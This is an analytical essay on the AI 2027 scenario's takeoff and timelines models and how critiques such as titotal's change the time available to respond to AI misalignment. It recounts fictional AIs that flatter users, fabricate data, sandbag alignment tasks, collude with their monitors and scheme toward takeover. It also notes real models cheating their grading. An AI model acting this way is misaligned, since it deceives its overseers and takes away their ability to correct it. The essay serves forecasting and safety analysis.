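# How critiques of the AI 2027 takeoff model change the time available to respond to misalignment

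## What the response window is and where AI 2027 puts it

AI 2027 is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who both came from AI policy; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and within a year its AI goes from replacing programmers to surpassing people at every kind of mental work. When the company finds signs that its best system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its developers tried to give it, only a few months remain in which anyone could respond.

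Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, and that in July 2026 the group behind it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Critics have disputed the scenario's forecasts, and the group has revised them. Much of that dispute is about when the dangerous period would begin, but how much time people would have to react depends on how long that period lasts.

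### What kind of forecast it is

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted *AI 2027* to be a story concrete enough to argue with. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they still call much of the result guesswork. In an August 2026 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), Lifland said the story was meant to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Any single detail may therefore be unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals the story assigns to its misaligned AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

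According to a note added in November 2025, the year in AI 2027's title was its authors' modal forecast, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was 2030. AI 2027 describes the pace of events within 2027, however, as "roughly our median guess", and adds that things could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. Showing that the pace is wrong would therefore challenge the authors' central estimate, whereas showing that 2027 is too early would challenge a date they already considered on the early side.

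### The milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides the path to superintelligence into four steps, defined roughly as follows. The dates come from the story's racing ending.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | March 2027 |
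| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI research, including the choice of experiments, as well as the best human researcher and with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research at a level further above the best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

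The third step is larger than it sounds because the scale is logarithmic. If the best researcher at a company is four times as good as the median one, doubling that gap means squaring the ratio, so an SIAR would be sixteen times as good as the best researcher.

The debate also often uses two other measures, the progress multiplier and the time horizon. The progress multiplier (or uplift) is the number of weeks that people without AI help would need to match one week of AI-assisted software research. It accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but it covers only progress in algorithms. The supply of computing power grows at its own pace, so a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. The time horizon measures capability by the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human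 would need. AI 2027 cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

### From the first lies to the vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches the superhuman coder (SC) milestone in March 2027 with Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because extra coding labour runs into bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

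In AI 2027, problems with Agent-3 appear in April. It flatters its users and covers up its failures, and before its honesty training it sometimes fabricates data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the safety team has no test that would show whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. People also need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one. The scenario's notes classify Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarial, meaning that it tries to look good to the company but does not plot against it.

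The scenario's list of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, and the narrative introduces Agent-4 in September, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed. The progress multiplier is also about 50, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 wants to keep growing and avoid being shut down, and it plots to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's.

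Two findings suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed copies had been trying to do them badly. Probes, which detect certain topics in a network's internal activity, also keep flagging deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 does unrelated work. The probes raise false alarms too, so the evidence isn't proof. The alignment researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Management hesitates because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

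In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The scenario splits into two branches when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In AI 2027's racing ending, which the authors considered more plausible, the vote is 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally in November. Superintelligence follows in December, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent systems, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the racing ending.

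### The two ends of the window

The response window is the time from credible evidence that the leading AI system is misaligned to the point where people can no longer correct it. Its length depends a good deal on how one defines "credible evidence" and "can no longer correct."

The response window in AI 2027 could start at several points. Agent-3's dishonesty in April is the first warning sign at the level of a superhuman coder. The September memo is the first evidence that a system is working against the company, and people outside the company first hear of it through the October leak. Strong evidence turns up only in the slowdown ending, where investigators isolate the copies of Agent-4 from one another, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They discover that Agent-4 had hidden its research in order to align its successor to itself, and OpenBrain finally shuts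 it down. Nobody obtains this evidence in the racing ending, because getting it required restricting Agent-4 first, which a committee that insisted on proof before acting would never have done.

The end of the window is also hard to place. One candidate is November, when Agent-5, a system at the SIAR level, goes into use. Its monitors are two obsolete models and Agent-4, which colludes with it, and Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never sees anything that would lead the committee to call a halt. The other candidate is December, when ASI arrives. In the racing ending, this is "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, and people could likely still have pulled the plug had they tried. The physical ability to stop the system therefore lasts about a month longer than the flow of honest evidence, but without that evidence people have no reason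 to use it. The killings of 2030 come far too late to mark the end of the window, since the AIs already run the economy and the military by then.

Counted in calendar months, the story gives these windows:

| Start | To Agent-5 (November 2027) | To ASI (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3's dishonesty, April 2027 | 7 | 8 |
| SAR, August 2027 | 3 | 4 |
| Internal memo, September 2027 | 2 | 3 |
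| Leak to the press, October 2027 | 1 | 2 |
| Contradictory lies, October 2027 (slowdown ending only) | No Agent-5 | 6 (ASI in April 2028) |

The scenario dates events by the month, so any of these figures could be off by nearly a month in either direction. Even so, the figures for the racing ending range from one month to eight, before any change to the assumed speed of AI progress. The figures that start in April somewhat overstate the time available, because the evidence at that point concerns an earlier system with a milder problem. The figures that start in October matter most for anyone outside the company. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, concludes that a takeoff of about a year leaves no time for a grassroots campaign or even for safety legislation, so the outcome depends on company insiders. The scenario supports his conclusion, since ten committee members decide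 what to do even after the public learns of the danger.

Unless otherwise specified, "response window" here means the time from SAR to ASI, which is four months in the story. This is the most practical measure for comparing forecasts because forecasting models give dates for milestones, but not for events such as someone writing a memo. It slightly overstates the time available to respond, because people need time to notice what a new system is doing, which takes about a month in the story.

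Detection could take longer, or never happen. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch scheming like Agent-4's, given that the system is already somewhat superhuman at AI research. If nobody catches it, the window never opens, and a slower takeoff helps only if it also makes detection more likely. The window might also close earlier than the table suggests. By September, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario that starts from AI 2027, drops the assumption that the company shuts Agent-4 down after learning that it is misaligned. If a SAR can resist a shutdown, people may lose control at about the time they discover the misalignment.

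AI 2027's estimate of the pace is also uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. If that factor applies evenly to the months after SAR, the four-month window could last anywhere from three and a half weeks to 20 months.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timelines forecast estimates when the first milestone, here the superhuman coder (SC), will arrive. A takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast assumes an SC in March 2027 and estimates only what follows. Measured time horizons are used in timelines forecasts, while the progress multiplier is used mainly in takeoff forecasts.

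Suppose a critic persuades everyone that the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive in March 2029 instead, and nothing else changes. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) then arrives in August 2029 and ASI in December 2029. People gain two years to pass laws, train staff and build better probes, which may be very valuable. But those two years come before the evidence of misalignment appears, so OpenBrain still has three months left when the memo circulates.

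The two forecasts are not quite independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles that could block a SAR in 2027 would also have blocked the SC, so an early SC is a sign that few obstacles remain. If the SC came two years late, AI research might be harder than they thought, and the later steps could take longer too. That would lengthen the window by slowing the takeoff, which a critic would have to argue for separately.

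A later SC directly lengthens the window only if the evidence arrives before the SC. If researchers find credible signs of misalignment in January 2027, they have 11 months until ASI on AI 2027's dates. If the SC slips to March 2029, ASI slips with it, and the evidence still arrives in January 2027, they have 35 months.

Early evidence of this sort is plausible. In the story, Agent-1, a system from late 2025, already hides its failures in a few rigged demonstrations. AI 2027's notes also cite a real case from before publication, in which OpenAI researchers caught models cheating on their grading, partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. But the evidence has to bear on the later systems that matter. If misbehaviour appears only once a model is capable enough to deceive its overseers, a delay in capabilities delays the evidence by the same amount, and the window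 stays just as short. Misbehaviour that appears earlier helps only if people treat it as a warning about later models. In the story, OpenBrain's staff see Agent-1 and Agent-3 lie, patch what they can and carry on.

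## The AI 2027 takeoff model and the months it implies

In the story, superintelligence (ASI) arrives four months after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that pace in the takeoff forecast they published with the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast helped the team decide how far apart to place the milestones, but that they wrote it mainly to explain their thinking and did not copy its results exactly into the story. The forecast is more useful than the story's dates for judging critiques, because anyone who disputes one of its inputs can work out how many months the change would add.

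### How the model works

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate the human-only time, which is how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone if OpenBrain had built a superhuman coder (SC) but could not use it for research. They assume a fixed number of researchers, the existing chips and no larger training runs. They then divide the human-only time by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI makes research. In an example Lifland gave on AXRP, a step that would take people three years takes three-fifths of a year if the AI makes research five times faster.

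Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The human-only time already includes this difficulty, since the imaginary human team would face it too. The multiplier compares the speed of research with and without AI at the same point on the path, so dividing the human-only time by it counts the difficulty exactly once.

The multiplier also changes during each stage, because the AI improves on the way to the next milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate a multiplier for each milestone and run a simulation in which it climbs from one value to the next. They count only software improvements, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

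### How long people would need without AI

For the stage from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack and guessed how long people would take to supply it. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| What separates the SC from a SAR | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training tasks that need no extra computing power | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
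| New training tasks that need much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects how bad people are at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. If choosing experiments turns out to be easier for AI than coding, the first SC will already be a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland combine the other cases into a distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

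AI 2027 calculates the length of the next stage, from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of all the research done so far multiplying the value of the AI's work by the same factor. The gap from SAR to SIAR is defined as twice the gap from a median-level AI to a SAR, so it should take twice as many doublings to cross.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that building the median-level AI takes about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate. They add 5 years to get from there to a SAR, slightly more than the 4 years from the SC, because they expect the median-level AI to arrive a little before the SC. This raises the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next stage has to multiply the total by 1.5 twice, to about 34 years, so people would need another 19 years.

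The 19-year figure is very sensitive to the 5-year estimate used to calculate it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's Case 2, people need 10 years to get from the median-level AI to a SAR. Total research then doubles from 10 years to 20, and the next stage, from SAR to SIAR, has to double it twice more, to 80, which would take people 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% interval for the 5-year estimate is 1 to 25 years, which translates into 2.3 to 380 years for the stage from SAR to SIAR.

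For the last stage, from SIAR to ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the AI must make about one and a half more jumps of the same size (80% interval 0.3 to 7.5). Most of this is needed because ASI has to outdo the best person in a whole profession by a wide margin, and the median professional is weaker than the median employee of a top AI company. The rest is needed to extend the AI's ability from AI research to every other kind of mental work. The resulting median is 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They think the upper end is probably too high.

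The allowance for other kinds of work is small because the forecasters expect most research skills to transfer. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader found this step under-argued given its importance to the conclusion. One of the forecasters replied that skill at long projects should carry over from one field to another, and that an AI that learns efficiently could pick up the missing knowledge fast. He also admitted that they had never properly justified the step. The step matters less if people lose control once an SIAR goes into use, as they may in the story, because the window would then close before this last stage began.

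On AXRP, Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of them, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

The LessWrong discussion reached the same conclusion. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI gives no help with 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. A commenter objected that a SAR, by definition, does every part of the research better than people do, so no such parts remain once it arrives. He suggested that the essay's author really disagreed with the human-only times, and the author agreed. On this view, the hard-to-automate tasks are a reason to think that each milestone takes longer to reach, and their effect on the window depends on which milestone they delay.

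### How much faster AI would make research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make software research about five times faster. It might speed up the coding itself 100-fold, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose and interpret them. They therefore guess how much else a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour:

- Give all its chips to the most important project for a while, instead of having them wait for that team to write code: 1.5 to 3 times faster.
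- Run smaller experiments where possible: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Waste less computing power on bugs and failed runs: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Test more variables in each experiment: 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- Lose some variety of thought, because the coders are copies of one another: 0.8 to 1 times.

The product of these guesses is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they settle on 5.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses three methods to estimate the multiplier for the SAR. Extending the list above to cover choosing experiments as well as coding them gave a multiplier of 417, which the forecast rejects because it seemed too high. The forecast acknowledges that this is also a reason to suspect that the multiplier of 5 is too high.

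Their second method imagines that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves each person a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of thinking. To estimate how much this shortage would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers in an informal Slack poll. The median answer was that research would go at 0.6 times its normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. A Twitter poll with 185 answers asked about having ten times more computing power, so it couldn't supply this figure directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, reasoning that work at the leading companies depends more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% of normal speed with a thirtieth of the computing power. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives an overall speedup of roughly 7 times.

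The extrapolation contains a small error, since the formula they give comes to 26%, which would make the result nearly 8. Their downward adjustment of the poll's median has a larger effect. With the original median of 0.6, the result would have been about 14.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply the 7 by 3, a guess at the benefit of having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. For the 2.5, they asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, which counts half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After a discount for the lack of variety among copies, the second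 method gives a multiplier of 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The third method uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues, with every copy working 30 times as fast. One expected ten years of AI progress to take four or five years, and another expected 60 years to take three. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the typical answer as a fivefold speed-up. They double it because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from growing computing power. They then multiply by the same 2.5 as before. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

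They were surprised at how well the two results agreed, and chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same eight people supplied the 2.5 in both calculations. The five interviewees may also be a skewed sample, since Forethought found them through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

The interviews also give some reason to doubt lists of separate speed-ups like the one behind the SC's multiplier. The interviewees estimated both the overall speed-up and the gains from particular improvements, such as bug-free experiments. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, multiplying the separate gains gives an average of 14, almost three times the direct estimates of the overall speed-up. If their own list overstates the speed-up in the same way, an SC would make research only about twice as fast.

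The higher multipliers also come from the eight-person survey. Considering only research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, respondents gave a median estimate that a company of the best researchers would be 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. An SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its multiplier is 250. The same reasoning would multiply this by about 18 for ASI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland use 8 to allow for weaker returns, which gives 2,000.

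These last two figures extrapolate from a difference between colleagues to systems far beyond any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by saying they see no sharp levelling off among the best human researchers and no reason why humans should be close to the limit. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles out. That seems to me a fair description of the evidence.

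### From human-only years to calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish the results of their simulation, but say only that the multiplier rises "exponentially" between milestones. The formula below is reconstructed from that description, and the months it gives are new calculations, not figures from their forecast.

Suppose that a stage needs H human-only years and that the multiplier climbs from m1 to m2, growing by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work. Each portion takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up all the portions gives the calendar time T:

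T = H × (1/m1 − 1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

From SAR to SIAR, H is 19 years and the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. The term in brackets is 0.036 and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so T is 19 × 0.036 / 2.30, or 0.30 years. That is 3.6 months. The same calculation for each stage gives:

| Stage | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier | Months by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
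| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 0.16 years (1.9 months) |

The second and third results match the published medians. The first is longer than the published median because it leaves out the 15% chance that the stage takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about 4 months, which rounds to the published 0.3 years. The 90th percentile becomes 0.96 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.95, so the formula is probably very close to their simulation.

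The response window, from SAR to ASI, is 5.5 months, the sum of the last two stages. This is a month and a half longer than in the story, and it is the baseline for measuring the critiques' effects.

Those 5.5 months do not depend on the SC's multiplier of 5. If a critic shows that automated coding would only double the speed of research, the SAR arrives later, but the window stays the same length. The window gets longer only if the later multipliers are also too high. They may well be, given how much guesswork they share, but the critic would have to show it.

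The window is so short because the AI keeps accelerating its own improvement. People working without AI would need 114 years to get from SAR to ASI. If AI's multiplier on research speed stayed at 25, the work would take over four and a half years. If the multiplier rose to 250 and then stopped, the window would be about 8 months. A ceiling on AI's research ability would therefore lengthen the window a great deal near the SAR level but fairly little near the SIAR level.

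### Why the published total is longer

The three stages in the table add up to about 10 months, or 9 with the published medians, while Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median of about a year from SC to ASI, with ASI arriving in April 2028. The two figures can both be right because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the stages' medians when the distributions are lopsided.

If a project has two stages, each equally likely to last 1, 3 or 12 months, the median for each stage is 3 months, but the median for the whole project is 13 months rather than 6. This is because at least one stage lasts 12 months in five of the nine equally likely combinations. Each stage of the takeoff model has a similar long tail, so there is a good chance that at least one will take much longer than its median.

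For the same reason, subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of the window. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for SAR and ASI are July 2027 and April 2028, nine months apart. Lifland told AXRP that in his newer forecasts, his median dates for two milestones are three years apart, but his median time between them is only about 1.25 years.

The 5.5 months assumes that every input takes its central value, but estimating the median window requires the whole range of human-only times. Applying the formula across the distributions that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe gives a median of a little over seven months from SAR to ASI, and roughly a 40% chance of more than a year. These figures are again a reconstruction, though the same procedure reproduces their median of 95 human-only years for the last stage. Their uncertainty therefore makes a window longer than 5.5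 months more likely than a shorter one. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a still slower takeoff, with a median of a year from SAR to SIAR alone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for the arrival of ASI has a long tail. Assuming an SC in March 2027, their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which leaves at least a 10% chance that software improvements alone won't produce ASI this century. A reader in the *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* discussion was puzzled that their graph seemed to drop to zero around 2032. Others explained that the remaining probability is spread over many years, at less than 1% a year.

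At the other end, going from SAR to SIAR, which would take 2.3 years with only humans doing the research, would take about two weeks. That is too little time for any committee to investigate a suspicious system, let alone replace it.

### How far the authors' own ranges move the window

This table changes the inputs one at a time to show which disagreements matter. The first row is the baseline, and every other row uses either a value that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider possible or a simple change to all their multipliers. In rows that change the SAR's multiplier, the SIAR's stays ten times the SAR's, and ASI's stays eight times the SIAR's.

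| Assumption | SAR to SIAR, months | SIAR to ASI, months | Response window, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Every multiplier halved | 7.1 | 3.8 | 11 |
| SAR multiplier of 8 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 17 |
| SAR multiplier of 139 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Case 2, last stage still 95 human-only years | 11.3 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Case 2, last stage recalculated | 11.3 | 11.3 | 23 |

Halving every multiplier doubles the length of every stage. The values of 8 and 139 are the ends of the second method's 90% interval for the SAR multiplier. With the same human-only times, 8 gives a window of 17 months, which is long enough to pass a law, and 139 gives one month, which is long enough only for a few meetings.

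Case 2 has two rows because its effect depends on the length of the last stage. If people would still need 95 years to get from SIAR to ASI, the window is 13 months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that stage from the earlier ones, and with Case 2's figures and one and a half jumps it comes to 560 human-only years, which makes the window almost two years. Five extra years of human work before the SAR quadruple the time available after it, because in the model a slower start implies that research yields less for each doubling of effort. Whether those returns are as high as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume is a separate dispute.

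Case 2 and a SAR multiplier of 8 together would give a window of almost six years. A critic can accept the model's structure and still choose numbers within its authors' ranges that make the takeoff slow enough for governments to act. The same ranges also allow a takeoff too fast for anyone to do much.

The published intervals understate this spread. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they lacked time to model uncertainty in the multipliers, so every simulation run uses exactly 25 for a SAR, even though their own estimates ranged from 8 to 139. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

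The AI 2027 takeoff model also leaves out growth in computing power. A company that kept adding chips would get through each stage sooner, so the omission makes the time available to respond look longer than it should. The effect is probably small over 5.5 months, when there is little time to build anything, and much larger in the runs where software progress stalls for years or decades. Many critics have the opposite worry, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold the multipliers down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this forecast, allows for growth in computing power.

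## titotal's critique of the timelines model and the authors' reply

The takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) argues that an SC could arrive that soon. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code behind that forecast and argued that its structure was questionable and that little evidence supported it. Titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but started reading when the scenario kept spreading.

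The AI Futures Project replied in late 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group admitted several errors, which moved the model's date by more than two years. It also said it should have relied more on the assumption that titotal had criticized most strongly.

### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods, and the dispute is mostly about the simpler one, which extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time in early 2025. It assumes this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder (SC).

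The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long that is. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, both in working time, where a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland set his threshold high to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. Reaching 10 working years from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings, and reaching 1.5 months takes 10.

If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon grows exponentially and reaches Lifland's threshold of 10 years in 73 months. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45%. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. In the superexponential case, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches the threshold in 37 months.

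The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they sell. It also shortens the whole path in all three cases because AI speeds up research along the way, so even the "exponential" case is faster than exponential in calendar time.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the first takes T0 months, n doublings take

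T0 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T0 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total gets closer and closer to 10 × T0 but never passes it. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. For a general cut α, the limit is T0/α. Solving for the horizon H after t months, with the forecasters' central values, gives

H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

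At 45 months, the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that, the formula's results are meaningless. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i.

The limit T0/α does not depend on the starting horizon. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for an SC was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The shorter horizon requires about 36 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would add more than 13 years to the wait for Lifland's threshold, but on the superexponential curve they add only eight months.

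The AI Futures Project accepts the arithmetic but considers it the wrong experiment. In its view, doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Following the curve back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling time of about 16 years, which puts an infinite horizon more than 160 years away. This is a good answer for anyone who already accepts that doublings get easier. But it also means that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on the current doubling time and how much each successive doubling time shrinks. The first comes from a short and noisy series of measurements, and the forecasters chose the second.

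The table shows how much those two numbers matter. The months are new calculations from the formulas above. They use Lifland's threshold of 10 working years and don't account for AI speeding up research.

| First doubling, months | Cut per doubling | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | None | 73 | Never |
| 4.5 | 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 15% | 28 | 30 |
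| 7 | None | 114 | Never |
| 7 | 10% | 57 | 70 |

In the April 2025 version, every superexponential run used a cut of exactly 10%. titotal found it "crazy" that the forecasters had attached no uncertainty to such an influential number. Lifland added uncertainty to it in May, and that change alone moved his median by about a month.

### Weak reasons and a poor fit

A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledges. But titotal objects that the forecasters gave little reason to choose this formula.

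One of their reasons was the faster doubling that METR had measured since 2024. titotal replies that progress may simply have moved to a faster exponential. METR had warned that the recent gains might be a one-time boost from companies starting to train models to carry out long tasks on their own.

The forecasters also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. With a 10% cut per doubling, going from a week to a year should be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this even for people, because an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials and copied code, whereas a year-long job takes years of experience. It seems even less likely for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects.

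A further argument, in a footnote, was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this supports the opposite conclusion. If GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained and newer models are released after one, then the models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, and real progress was slower than it looked. The AI Futures Project concedes the point.

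titotal then ran the simulation backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. In Lifland's version, AI makes research about 1.1 times faster at the start and 8.5 times faster by the time an SC arrives. Extending Jurkovic's version back to 2022 gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down, and implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. With these speed-ups included, the superexponential curve also missed METR's earlier measurements badly, while the exponential one came closer.

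The critique also concerns a graph on AI 2027's website that showed time horizons rising steeply. Kokotajlo and Alexander had compared the results of new models with this curve. The curve did not come from the simulation, and its caption described each doubling as taking 15% less time than the last. The AI Futures Project apologised and reported that a bug had also distorted the curve. It added that the curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the same results would have looked like stronger support if the authors had compared them with a typical run. The episode is a reason to distrust how the authors presented their evidence, but it doesn't change the forecast, because the simulation never used the graph.

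### Six curves through the same points

METR's time-horizon series had only 11 measurements at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and the two fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

To make the point more forcefully, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to ignore, and endorsed none of them. They give these dates for an SC:

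| Assumption about the horizon | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
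| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and replied that the measurements are too few and too noisy to be strong evidence for or against superexponential growth. Both sides therefore agree that the data can't settle which curve is right, so the choice depends on arguments about why long tasks are hard.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method depends less on the curve, and Lifland trusted it more. It estimates when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, then adds time for each ability those tasks do not test, such as handling large codebases and working without constant feedback. Lifland's central values add 18 months for the horizon and about 24 for the other gaps.

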